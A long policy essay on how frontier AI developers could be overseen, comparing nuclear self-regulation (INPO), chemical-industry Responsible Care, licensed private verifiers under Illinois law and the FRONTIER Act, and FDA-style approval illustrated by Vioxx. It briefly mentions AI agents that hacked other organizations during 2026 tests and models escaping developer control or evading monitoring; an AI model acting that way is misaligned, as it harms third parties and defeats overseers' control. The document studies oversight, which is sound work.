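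Every two years, a team of about 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites. A third of them were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were working staff from other plants who joined for just that inspection. Nobody could come from the utility being inspected. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took another week or two to write its report and review it with INPO's president. It watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at how staff followed up earlier mistakes. INPO discouraged box-ticking and did not write its reports as checklists.

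Much of oversight concerns conduct, which is difficult to write rules about. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* notes that Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), sorted the main lessons of Three Mile Island into management involvement, normative systems, learning from experience and professionalism. An experienced operator can probably recognize complacency in a control room more easily than a lawyer can define it in a rule.

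The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 percent got a 1, 40 to 50 percent a 2, and 10 to 15 percent a 3 or 4. A 5 meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. One executive said the meeting got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". At a dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, and a former chief nuclear officer compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award.

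Sites with top grades also paid lower premiums to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the plant owners belong to. The insurer required owners to be active INPO members or to show that they had equivalent oversight, and no owner had ever tried the second option. In 2011 the insurer could look at the grades in INPO's office but could not take copies. INPO writes in the NRC's more recent *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* that its members have now authorized it to give the insurer its full evaluation reports.

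INPO shares none of this with the public. It keeps grades and reports confidential, removes a plant's name before sharing lessons from it, and expects members to keep its documents out of lawsuits. It argues that staff would otherwise stop speaking frankly. It is open with a plant's competitors, insurers and, to a lesser extent, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects plants. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the owner hasn't reported it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out.

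### How much INPO's power depends on the regulator

Devanney, a commentator who admires INPO and calls the NRC's inspectors "inept", stresses that no law or executive order created the institute. Devanney attributes its creation to Three Mile Island, which made plant owners realize that they in effect insured one another under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability.

The case that established INPO's authority suggests the regulator mattered more than this account implies. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not respond adequately. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a plan for restarting, an industry panel convened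 by INPO condemned it as seriously flawed, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. The oil spill commission treats this as the moment INPO proved its clout, and it did, but INPO had known about the problems for years and could not fix them by persuasion. Its criticism led to the executives' removal only after the NRC had closed the plant and the owner needed its permission to reopen.

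The industry's performance improved a great deal. By 2011, plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns each year, and the commission reports a sixfold fall in collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s. According to INPO, the median plant's capability factor, the share of full output it can produce, was above 93 percent at the end of 2024. Radiation doses and industrial accidents were near record lows. However, emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, after two record-low years, and INPO admits its goal of halving serious events from the 2021 level is "proving to be challenging".

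It is hard to tell how much credit INPO deserves. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, says self-regulation transformed nuclear safety, and the publisher calls its success "surprising". The commission was more cautious, concluding that INPO appeared to have helped. Jeff Place of INPO gives the utilities' own teams "the bulk of the credit" in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). The accident also brought more regulation and tougher enforcement, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out, and that alone could explain some of the gains. The utilities' financial interest could also explain some of them, since a plant that rarely shuts down sells more electricity.

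Comparing members with non-members can't separate these causes, because every company licensed to run an American nuclear plant has belonged to INPO continuously. The case for INPO therefore rests mostly on what people saw it do, such as inspecting thoroughly and helping to remove bad managers. These observations are decent evidence that peer inspection adds something to a strong regulator, but no evidence that it works without one.

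INPO is also a weaker precedent for the Frontier Model Forum than it first appears. The institute relies on the idea that the industry as a whole knows best, and it attracts the experts it needs by paying salaries that a government agency can't match. But it doesn't accept that each company knows its own plant best, since it bars a utility's staff from inspecting their own site and doesn't let a plant choose the timing or depth of an inspection.

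### Responsible Care

The chemical industry has a looser program, Responsible Care, which Canadian companies launched in 1985, the year after the disastrous gas leak in Bhopal, India. It has since spread to 53 countries. Members promise to keep improving their health, safety and environmental performance, and the American Chemistry Council, the US trade association, can expel those that don't comply. According to an analysis that the oil spill commission cites, the program has worked less through the threat of expulsion than through executives of leading firms pressuring laggards at industry meetings.

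In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether Responsible Care worked. American factories above a certain size must report their toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency whether or not their owners belong to the program, so the researchers had the comparison group that nuclear power lacks. They took the reports for 1987 to 1996, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared each factory's emissions with those expected for its size and type. By this measure, members improved more slowly over time than non-members.

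King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can enjoy the reputation of a member without doing the work. Their result doesn't prove that joining made companies worse, since companies that expected trouble cutting their emissions may have been keener to join. The data also cover only toxic releases, so they would miss improvements in emergency planning. Still, members fell behind other companies on pollution, so there is little sign that the program reduced it. The peer pressure that the commission's source describes may well have existed, but it was too weak to show up in the emissions.

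The commission describes another failure, this one by electric utilities, the industry that founded INPO. Utilities that opposed regulation of toxic coal ash adopted a voluntary "Action Plan" for managing it, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back from regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Utilities policed one another closely over reactors, which the NRC could shut down, but did much worse with ash, where no regulator backed up the plan. Reactors are also more frightening than ash, so the regulator may not explain the whole difference.

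### Whether AI developers are more like utilities or chemical companies

Most of INPO's advantage seems to have come from three things. Its members believed that one company's accident would hurt them all, they could punish a member that fell behind, and a regulator could close a plant if they failed.

AI developers share a reputation only to a degree. After incidents at three companies, the White House called in six, and the public probably doesn't distinguish much between one company's rogue model and another's. But the export-control order shut down Anthropic's models and left its rivals free to serve the customers who had lost them. Nuclear utilities in 1979 had little to gain from another utility's disgrace because most had their own territories, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers.

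That rivalry would also make peer inspection awkward. In the equivalent of an INPO visit, OpenAI's engineers would spend two weeks inside Anthropic. The commission expected oil companies to resist this to protect their secrets, and Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* adds that joint action by competing executives raises antitrust problems that regulated utilities largely avoid. Neither obstacle seems insurmountable. Some developers already admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators with access close to an employee's, so inspectors need not come from rivals. Nuclear operators were not always close, either. Rees found that before Three Mile Island each utility behaved like an "island unto itself".

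Punishment is much weaker among AI developers. No body grades them against one another, and nobody has announced a penalty for breaking the accord. A company expelled from the Frontier Model Forum would lose some prestige, whereas a utility that left INPO would risk losing its insurance. The Forum and the accord also cover different companies, since Microsoft helped to found the Forum but has not signed the accord. For offshore drilling, the commission suggested that the government could make membership of a safety institute a condition of leasing the seabed. The closest equivalent for AI would be for the government to refuse to buy models from a company without a recent, satisfactory audit. That would be a real penalty and might not need a new law.

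If the industry did set up its own institute, it should keep the institute separate from its lobbyists. The commission rejected the American Petroleum Institute as a home for oil-industry inspections because of its long record of opposing safety rules. INPO avoids promoting nuclear power in public or to legislators, for fear of damaging its credibility.

The lack of a regulator is the most serious difference. The NRC licenses every reactor and enforces written rules, so a utility knows roughly what will get its plant closed and can use INPO's help to avoid it. Washington has shown that it can stop an AI company's models for nineteen days, which is enough to frighten the others. But a developer can't work to meet criteria it hasn't seen, and its rivals can't warn it that it is about to fail them. Fear of an unpredictable government gives companies a reason to stay on good terms with officials,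 but not necessarily to make their models safer. De Mooy proposes publishing the kinds of capability that trigger a review, limiting the review's length, and releasing the model by default when time runs out unless officials cite a legal power to hold it. The government could do all of this while keeping the tests classified, and companies would then have something definite to hold each other to.

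## The case for private inspectors licensed by the state

American AI developers can't aim to meet the government's safety criteria while those criteria are secret. Supporters of licensed private inspectors instead want the state to say publicly what result it wants and let competing private firms work out how to check for it. The state would license these firms and could put a bad one out of business. Illinois already requires private audits but doesn't license the auditors, and a bill in Congress would introduce licensing.

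The plan suits dangers that occur often enough to be counted, such as car crashes. It is harder to apply to rare catastrophes, the main focus of the Illinois law and the federal bill.

### Letting private regulators compete

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the theory in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that legislators lack the expertise to turn what the public wants into technical rules, while companies that police themselves have the expertise but don't answer to voters. Their solution is to make companies buy regulation from private firms that the government licenses. For driverless cars, it could work like this:

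1. The government sets a maximum rate of serious crashes per million miles.
2. Private regulators apply for licenses by showing how they would keep their customers' cars below that rate.
3. Every driverless-car company has to hire one of them and follow its rules.
4. The government watches the crash figures and takes away the license of any regulator whose customers keep missing the target.

A private regulator that finds a cheaper way to catch faulty software can win customers, so it has a reason to invest in better tests. A lenient regulator would also win customers, but only until the crash figures reflected its leniency.

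Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has advised the Trump White House, would let each company decide whether to take part. Under his proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a developer certified by a private body would be protected from lawsuits over what customers do with its models. The nonprofit Fathom campaigns for laws based on similar bodies, which it calls independent verification organizations (IVOs).

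Hadfield and Clark's version requires every company to be inspected, while Ball's is voluntary. A developer would join Ball's scheme if the legal protection was worth more than the cost of the examination. Many probably would, since fear of lawsuits is one of their main reasons for avoiding outside scrutiny. But the protection would cause some injured people to lose claims they could otherwise have won.

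Both versions depend on the state being able to tell a good private regulator from a bad one. For car safety, it can count crashes. But suppose two private regulators each oversee five AI developers. The good one keeps each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe to 0.1 percent a year, and the bad one lets it reach 1 percent. After ten years, the good regulator has a 95 percent chance of having had no catastrophes, but the bad one still has a 60 percent chance. The government probably couldn't tell them apart by their results for a decade, and it might then find out from a disaster.

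So the state would have to judge the verifiers' methods instead of their results, which is difficult. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and adds that there is little agreement on the main risks or how they might arise. An agency that licenses verifiers would need staff who could tell a good test from a bad one. Private regulation would save the government some work, but the government would still need more expertise than the theory suggests.

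### What Illinois requires

Despite the trade groups' opposition, the Illinois General Assembly passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* by 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The act's audit rule covers any company that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. From January 1, 2028, these companies must each publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year.

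The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model could be dangerous, protects unreleased weights, and manages the risks of using its own models internally. But the act lets the company choose the approach. The company must define a threshold for dangerous capabilities, for example, but can set it wherever it likes.

The auditor checks whether the company has "substantially complied" with this part of the act, including whether it published its framework, followed it, and issued a report with each new frontier model. The auditor doesn't judge whether the framework is good.

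The company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it has published under the act. It may stop the auditor from copying documents or taking notes, and may require the auditor to read them on its premises. These are reasonable precautions for model weights, but a ban on notes would make a long audit hard. The act doesn't mention interviewing staff or testing models. A good auditor would ask to do both, and a company could argue that neither counts as "materials".

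The auditor's report must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, assess the company's internal controls, and disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency-management agency. The act does not entitle those officials to the unredacted report, even if they ask for it.

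Only the attorney general can enforce the act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered and a negligible share for the largest, so public exposure of a violation would probably hurt a company more than the fine.

A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so every specific promise in it is a legal risk. A cautious lawyer would advise making fewer of them. The act offsets this a little by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so it can't quietly delete an inconvenient promise. But the act doesn't stop a company from writing a vague framework in the first place.

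The audit still seems worth having, because from 2028 someone other than the developer will have checked whether it follows its own rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the law firm Skadden, suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. A trial would cost little for a company that follows its rules, and it would help a company that wrongly believes it does.

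### How the FRONTIER Act would work

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the federal bill on July 23, 2026, and the House sent it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes an audit much like the one in Illinois and adds a stricter check for the biggest companies.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Outside check |
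|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit of compliance with its own framework |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

To enter a tier, a company must have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and pass both financial tests. Because of the revenue test, a laboratory that spent $20 billion developing a dangerous model and sold nothing would be in neither tier, unless an affiliate had the revenue. It would also escape the Illinois audit. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford an audit, but spending would be just as good a guide.

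The federal compliance audit improves on the Illinois version by giving the auditor access to staff and systems as well as documents. The government would also set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law, so a company couldn't pass just by keeping very weak promises.

The licensed verifier must judge whether a very large developer's framework, governance, monitoring and response to detected risks are adequate. This adequacy review, which Illinois leaves out, covers models the company uses internally as well as those it releases.

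The bill's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", defined as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, through acts such as a cyberattack or escaping its developer's control.

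Weighing a model's expected benefits against its expected harm is a strange task to give an inspector. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $300 billion in benefits and thinks the worrying disaster would cost $3 trillion. On a plain reading, the model passes as long as the chance of disaster is below 10 percent. An aviation regulator would not accept such odds. The test also permits more danger the more useful a model is, and two honest verifiers could easily put the chance of disaster at 1 percent and 15 percent and reach opposite verdicts.

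Hadfield and Clark's plan depends on the state choosing the outcome. The bill's sponsors have left much of that choice to the verifiers, who have no better claim than anyone else to decide how much risk the public should bear. The Commerce Department could fix this in its regulations, because under the bill it must set minimum requirements for assessments. A limit on the probability of catastrophe, regardless of the benefits, would be a better standard, though verifiers would still struggle to estimate that probability.

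**Getting a license.** An applicant submits a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill relies on to run the system. The plan sets out:

- the tests and measures the applicant would use
- how it would prescribe corrections and check that the company made them
- how it would keep its methods up to date
- who would do the work, including subcontractors, and their qualifications

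The Under Secretary can grant a license only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks may advise on the decision. Verifiers can therefore use different methods, as Hadfield and Clark would want, but only methods the government has already examined.

**Doing the assessment.** The developer must give the verifier prompt access to unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information it reasonably needs. It may impose security rules, which have to be narrowly tailored, and the verifier's report must describe any important limit on what it could see. The bill then sets a timetable:

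1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days of receiving it, the developer tells the verifier in writing what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections.
3. Within another 7 days, the verifier gives the developer a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the government its own account, which includes the verifier's opinion. By the same deadline it publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

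The federal bill sends the report to the developer and officials at the same time, which is one of its best features. In Illinois, the company receives the report first and passes on a redacted copy. Under the federal bill, a company couldn't withhold a bad report or tell officials only the favorable parts, as Cruise's staff did after the San Francisco crash. The bill's verification rules don't stop a verifier from showing the developer a draft, though, so the two could still bargain over the wording before the official copy goes out.

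The bill allows for how much AI can change in six months. If new information means an earlier favorable verdict no longer holds, the verifier has seven days to send a supplemental report. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce earlier findings. The bill doesn't say that a different verifier has to reproduce them, but it should, because a firm that checks its own work has a reason to get the same answer.

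When a verifier determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue an emergency order stopping or restricting the model. The 72 hours begin when the verifier makes its determination, not when it first sees worrying evidence, so a nervous verifier could spend weeks deciding before the deadline applies.

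A developer that refuses access, misses a deadline or misleads the government faces fines of up to $1 million a day, far more than in Illinois. The verification rules are less clear about a developer that cooperates fully but rejects the verifier's advice. The developer has to describe its response, the verifier will presumably write that the response is inadequate, and the public will eventually see some of this. The bill leaves the Commerce Department to specify when corrections are mandatory. Without strong regulations on mandatory corrections, a developer could repeatedly fail assessments and continue as before, as long as no verifier called the danger imminent.

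The U.S. House of Representatives text would require the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's license for reasons that include a misleading plan, a serious failure to follow the plan, a loss of independence from the industry, and methods that new technology has made obsolete. A verifier would also lose its license if a model it had verified fell short of the bill's standard, unless it could show that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

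This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems, perhaps too strong. A firm worried about its license might list every conceivable weakness so that it could later show it had reported the one that mattered. But the developer chooses and pays the firm, which gives the firm a reason to please it. The bill also shields verifiers from nearly all lawsuits, so the license is the main thing they stand to lose.

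### What the company gets out of it

California considered a different bargain in SB 813, which failed. As introduced in 2025, the bill would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and developers that obtained it would have gained some protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The bill resembled Ball's proposal, and Fathom supported it.

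| Scheme | Who licenses the checker | What the checker judges | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Nobody, though the act lists qualifications | Compliance with the act, including the company's own framework | It avoids fines |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Nobody, though the bill lists qualifications | Compliance with the company's own framework | It avoids fines, and might satisfy Illinois as well |
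| FRONTIER Act, verification | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Whether the company's precautions are adequate | It avoids fines, but the verification rules give it no protection from lawsuits |
| California's SB 813, as introduced | The attorney general | Whether a model's risks are acceptably low, under the checker's approved plan | Some protection from lawsuits |

SB 813 gave companies a reason to accept inspection without forcing them to, which is an advantage when legislators keep removing compulsory audits from bills. But a certificate that the developer had paid for would have made it harder for someone injured by a certified model to win a lawsuit. The attorney general's office is also an odd choice to judge methods for testing AI, since it mostly employs lawyers.

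The federal bill is better for the public because it doesn't take away anyone's legal claims in return for an inspection. It offers companies less, which may make it harder to pass, but one benefit to them is that a single federal audit could satisfy both federal and Illinois law. Illinois lets a developer comply by following a federal law instead, if that law includes independent audits and the state's emergency-management agency designates it as at least substantially equivalent. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises developers to watch this provision.

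Connecticut is starting with a pilot, which is sensible given how little anyone knows about whether verifiers would agree. A pilot would be most useful if it had two verifiers assess the same system separately and published how far their findings differed. If the findings differ a lot, it is too early to attach legal consequences to either verdict.

### The 10²⁶ threshold

The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both define a "frontier model" by the 10²⁶ threshold. In December 2026, this stopped looking like a reliable way to identify the most capable models.

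Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that set new performance records, according to figures from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Critics of compute thresholds had predicted that better algorithms would let capable models fall below the threshold, and one of the leading developers has now confirmed that this happened.

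The Illinois and federal texts use almost the same words to define what counts as training: the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major modification. Developers first pretrain a model to predict large amounts of text, then use reinforcement learning and other later training to teach it to do things such as writing code and solving problems. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, someone at Anthropic clarified that Kaplan's figure includes later training as well. So the models are below the line even when both stages are counted.

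Anthropic probably won't escape either law. Training one model above the threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's largest models are above it. But most of the duties apply to individual models. Illinois requires a framework that covers the company's "frontier models" and a public report when it releases one. A developer could comply fully while leaving out its smaller models, including ones that outperform all of a rival's models above the threshold. A company with no model above 10²⁶ would have no duties, however capable its models or large its revenue.

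Neither text mentions distillation, in which a developer uses a large model's answers to train a smaller one. The smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability with far less computing. It is unclear whether the computing used for the larger model counts toward the smaller one's total, and a developer would naturally say it doesn't.

The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. Every two years the Under Secretary has to review it and decide "whether an increase is warranted". Under the bill, the threshold should also cover the models that pose catastrophic risk, considering advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. These instructions conflict because such advances are a reason to lower the threshold. If developers need a third as much computing to build a model as dangerous as last year's, a threshold that was right last year should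 fall by two thirds.

The one-way rule addresses a reasonable concern among companies, which don't want an official to extend the law to small developers without a vote in Congress. But the revenue and spending tests already keep small developers out of the audits. Lowering the compute threshold would mainly give them extra reporting duties, and the sponsors could exempt them from those too.

Measuring something other than computing power won't solve the problem by itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers set limits partly by pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to using it as a limit. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133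 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capability, because later training had improved them. A limit on loss alone would push developers to do more of that later training. Kaplan would rather combine tests of what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building its successors.

Test results are a better guide to danger than the number of operations used in training, but a company can't know them before it has trained the model, and it needs to know whether the law applies to it. The simplest fix is to use the spending tests to decide which companies the law covers, since a company knows whether it has spent $10 billion developing general-purpose AI. The law could then cover those companies' most capable models, with no compute threshold, and let the verifier decide which ones need close attention. If Congress wants to keep the threshold, it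 should at least let the Under Secretary lower it.

### Whether there are enough verifiers

Opponents of the Illinois bill said that the AI auditing profession didn't exist yet, and their concern about the skills it needs was reasonable. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects the act's requirements to leave far fewer candidates for the work in the short term. Financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence from the companies. The firm suggests that businesses that already audit cybersecurity or algorithms might learn the other skills they need by 2028.

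The British government's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimated that 524 firms in the United Kingdom sold services for checking AI, including 84 that specialized in them. A system of licensed inspectors could build on this trade, but the estimate probably doesn't mean that hundreds of firms could judge a frontier developer. Checking whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly doesn't prepare a firm to decide whether a model could escape its developer's control.

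Few firms are needed, though. If all six signatories of the White House accord counted as very large developers, the federal bill would require at least twelve verification reports and six compliance audits a year. Three or four good verifiers could do that. The bill also allows a verifier to hire specialists for parts of an assessment while staying responsible for the whole, so an accounting firm could bring in biologists and security researchers. The first few assessments would probably have to work this way.

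A shortage is therefore less worrying than a market with very few sellers and buyers. With three verifiers and six developers, each verifier would have about two customers and would lose half its income if one left. Revoking one verifier's license would leave two of the biggest AI companies without a verifier, and the other two verifiers might not have the staff to take them on. Officials would be tempted to give a bad verifier another chance, which would weaken the threat that is supposed to keep verifiers honest. Verifiers would also compete less on method than Hadfield and Clark hope.

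The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report each year on how many verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. These reports would at least reveal any shortage of verifiers or lack of independence.

A shortage of verifiers could also stop verification from starting. The duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that has room for a customer. This is fair, since companies shouldn't be fined for not hiring a verifier when none is available. But if nobody qualifies, the duty never begins, and the companies that would have to provide most of the early demand would have no reason to hurry. The yearly compliance audit doesn't have this weakness because it starts on a fixed date.

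Congress could fix this by setting a date for verification too, and having government staff do the assessments until enough private firms qualify. The Commerce Department would need people able to examine a frontier model, but it would need them anyway to judge the plans of firms seeking a license.

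## The case for a public regulator that can approve, inspect and stop

Even with licensed private verifiers, the government would need staff who can tell whether a frontier model is dangerous. Supporters of a public regulator want those staff to examine the models directly and keep the dangerous ones off the market. A regulator can demand evidence, fine a company that withholds it and halt the product, while a private auditor who finds something alarming can only report it or refer it to someone in authority.

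Supporters also want companies to carry the burden of proof. Under pre-market approval, a company may not sell a product until a public authority accepts its evidence that the product is safe enough. This removes the company's incentive to avoid testing.

In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, proposes modelling AI oversight on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medicines. The new agency could see everything about a model, audit its developer and require reports of harm after release. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) looks for lessons in medicines, transport and food, but concedes that no industry is a perfect analogue for AI. Medicines are still the most complete example of this kind of regulation, since the state controls how companies test, make and sell them.

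### One painkiller, from first trial to withdrawal

Merck's painkiller Vioxx passed every stage of American drug approval but had to be withdrawn five years later. Its history shows how approval works and what it misses.

A company that wants to test an unapproved drug on people must first send the FDA its animal results, its manufacturing details and a plan for the trial. The FDA has 30 days to object, and can halt the trial later if it has concerns. An ethics committee must also approve the plan and the form that volunteers sign. The committee must include at least one non-scientist and at least one person with no other tie to the institution.

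Phase 1 of a drug trial usually involves 20 to 100 people and mainly tests which doses are safe. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or another treatment in several hundred to a few thousand patients. In many large trials, a safety board of outside experts reviews the results as they come in, while the company and the doctors still don't know which treatment each patient is getting. The board can recommend stopping the trial early.

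Merck applied to sell Vioxx in November 1998. The FDA's doctors and statisticians get data on individual patients as well as a company's conclusions, so they can redo the analysis. The agency approved Vioxx in May 1999 after a fast six-month review. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, told the Senate in 2004 that about 5,000 patients had taken the drug in the original trials, with no sign of extra heart attacks or strokes.

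**Monitoring after sale.** A later Merck trial with about 8,000 patients found more heart attacks among those on Vioxx than among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA received the results in 2000 but could not dictate the label's wording, and a warning appeared only in April 2002. In September 2004 the outside safety board of another trial recommended stopping that trial because patients on Vioxx were having about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as those on a placebo. Merck then withdrew the drug. *Risk of Acute Myocardial Infarction and Sudden Cardiac Death* (Graham et al., 2005) estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

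Vioxx supports the case for strong powers after approval more than it weakens the case for approval. Congress seems to have agreed, since in 2007 it let the FDA order label changes and require further studies of drugs already on sale. Trials are too small to rule out rare harms. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only a 26 percent chance of including at least one such death. Tests of AI models have the same weakness, and the harms that worry regulators most are much rarer and larger.

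Permission to test may be a more useful part of the FDA model to copy for AI than approval before sale, which people who want an FDA for AI usually emphasize. The AI agents that hacked other organizations in the summer of 2026 did so during tests, so a regulator that stepped in only before sale would have been too late to prevent the damage. Drug regulators require permission before human trials begin because an untested drug is most dangerous to the first people who take it.

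### When a factory turns inspectors away

The FDA often inspects a factory before approving a drug made there, and inspects it again after approval. Inspectors look at records and equipment as well as the product, because a sample of good pills is weak evidence about next month's batch.

In 2012 Congress gave drug companies a strong reason to let FDA inspectors in. Under the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act, a drug counts as "adulterated" if it comes from a factory whose owner delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses entry. Selling an adulterated drug is illegal. The FDA doesn't have to show that the drug is defective or even that the factory is dirty. Stalling can be enough, and the agency's guidance gives the example of leaving an inspector in a conference room for an unreasonable time without the necessary documents.

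The rule lets a company sell its product only if it gives inspectors access. A company that faces only a fine for refusing inspection can compare the fine with what it would lose from an inspection, and may sensibly choose the fine. It can't pay the fine and carry on if refusing also means losing its sales. An equivalent rule for AI would make it unlawful to sell access to a model whose developer had withheld test logs or kept inspectors away from staff. Cruise's experience suggests that this would work, since losing its permits seems to have hurt the company more than all its fines.

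A regulator's threat to stop a product is less convincing when customers badly need it. The FDA has at times allowed imports of particular drugs from factories it had otherwise barred, because patients would have gone without them. A regulator would face the same pressure if hospitals and banks relied on a single AI model. It should therefore be able to restrict some uses of a model, such as letting it act without supervision, so that it doesn't have to choose between a full shutdown and doing nothing.

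### What approval costs

Requiring approval keeps good products off the market as well as bad ones. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half after 1962, when Congress began requiring companies to prove that drugs worked. He concluded that patients had lost more from missing good drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones.

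Javorsky supports the FDA model but also takes its drawbacks seriously. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell about eightyfold. The rules can't explain the whole decline, since the measurement starts twelve years before the 1962 law and easy discoveries come first. But officials have more reason to fear approving a dangerous drug than delaying a good one. They may be called before Congress for the first mistake, while patients who die because of the second rarely know whom to blame. Javorsky adds that the expense prices out small companies, which then depend on large ones to bring their discoveries to market.

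Some of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers, which money could fix. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay the FDA when they apply, and the agency uses the fees to hire staff and commits to deadlines. The General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) reported in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002) that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose from about 3.1 percent in the eight years before the fees to 3.5 percent in the eight years after, a difference of about one drug given the few hundred approvals in each period.

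Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, tried to weigh the two effects. They estimated that faster access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn had taken at most 56,000. The second figure leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market, but the gap is wide enough that the fees were probably worthwhile.

The deadlines may have done some harm. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed their data. But Downing and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, found a similar pattern among 222 drugs and biological products approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third later had a safety problem that led to a withdrawal,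 a new boxed warning or a public alert. Products approved close to the deadline had nearly twice the rate of such problems as other products, while those reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of those reviewed more slowly.

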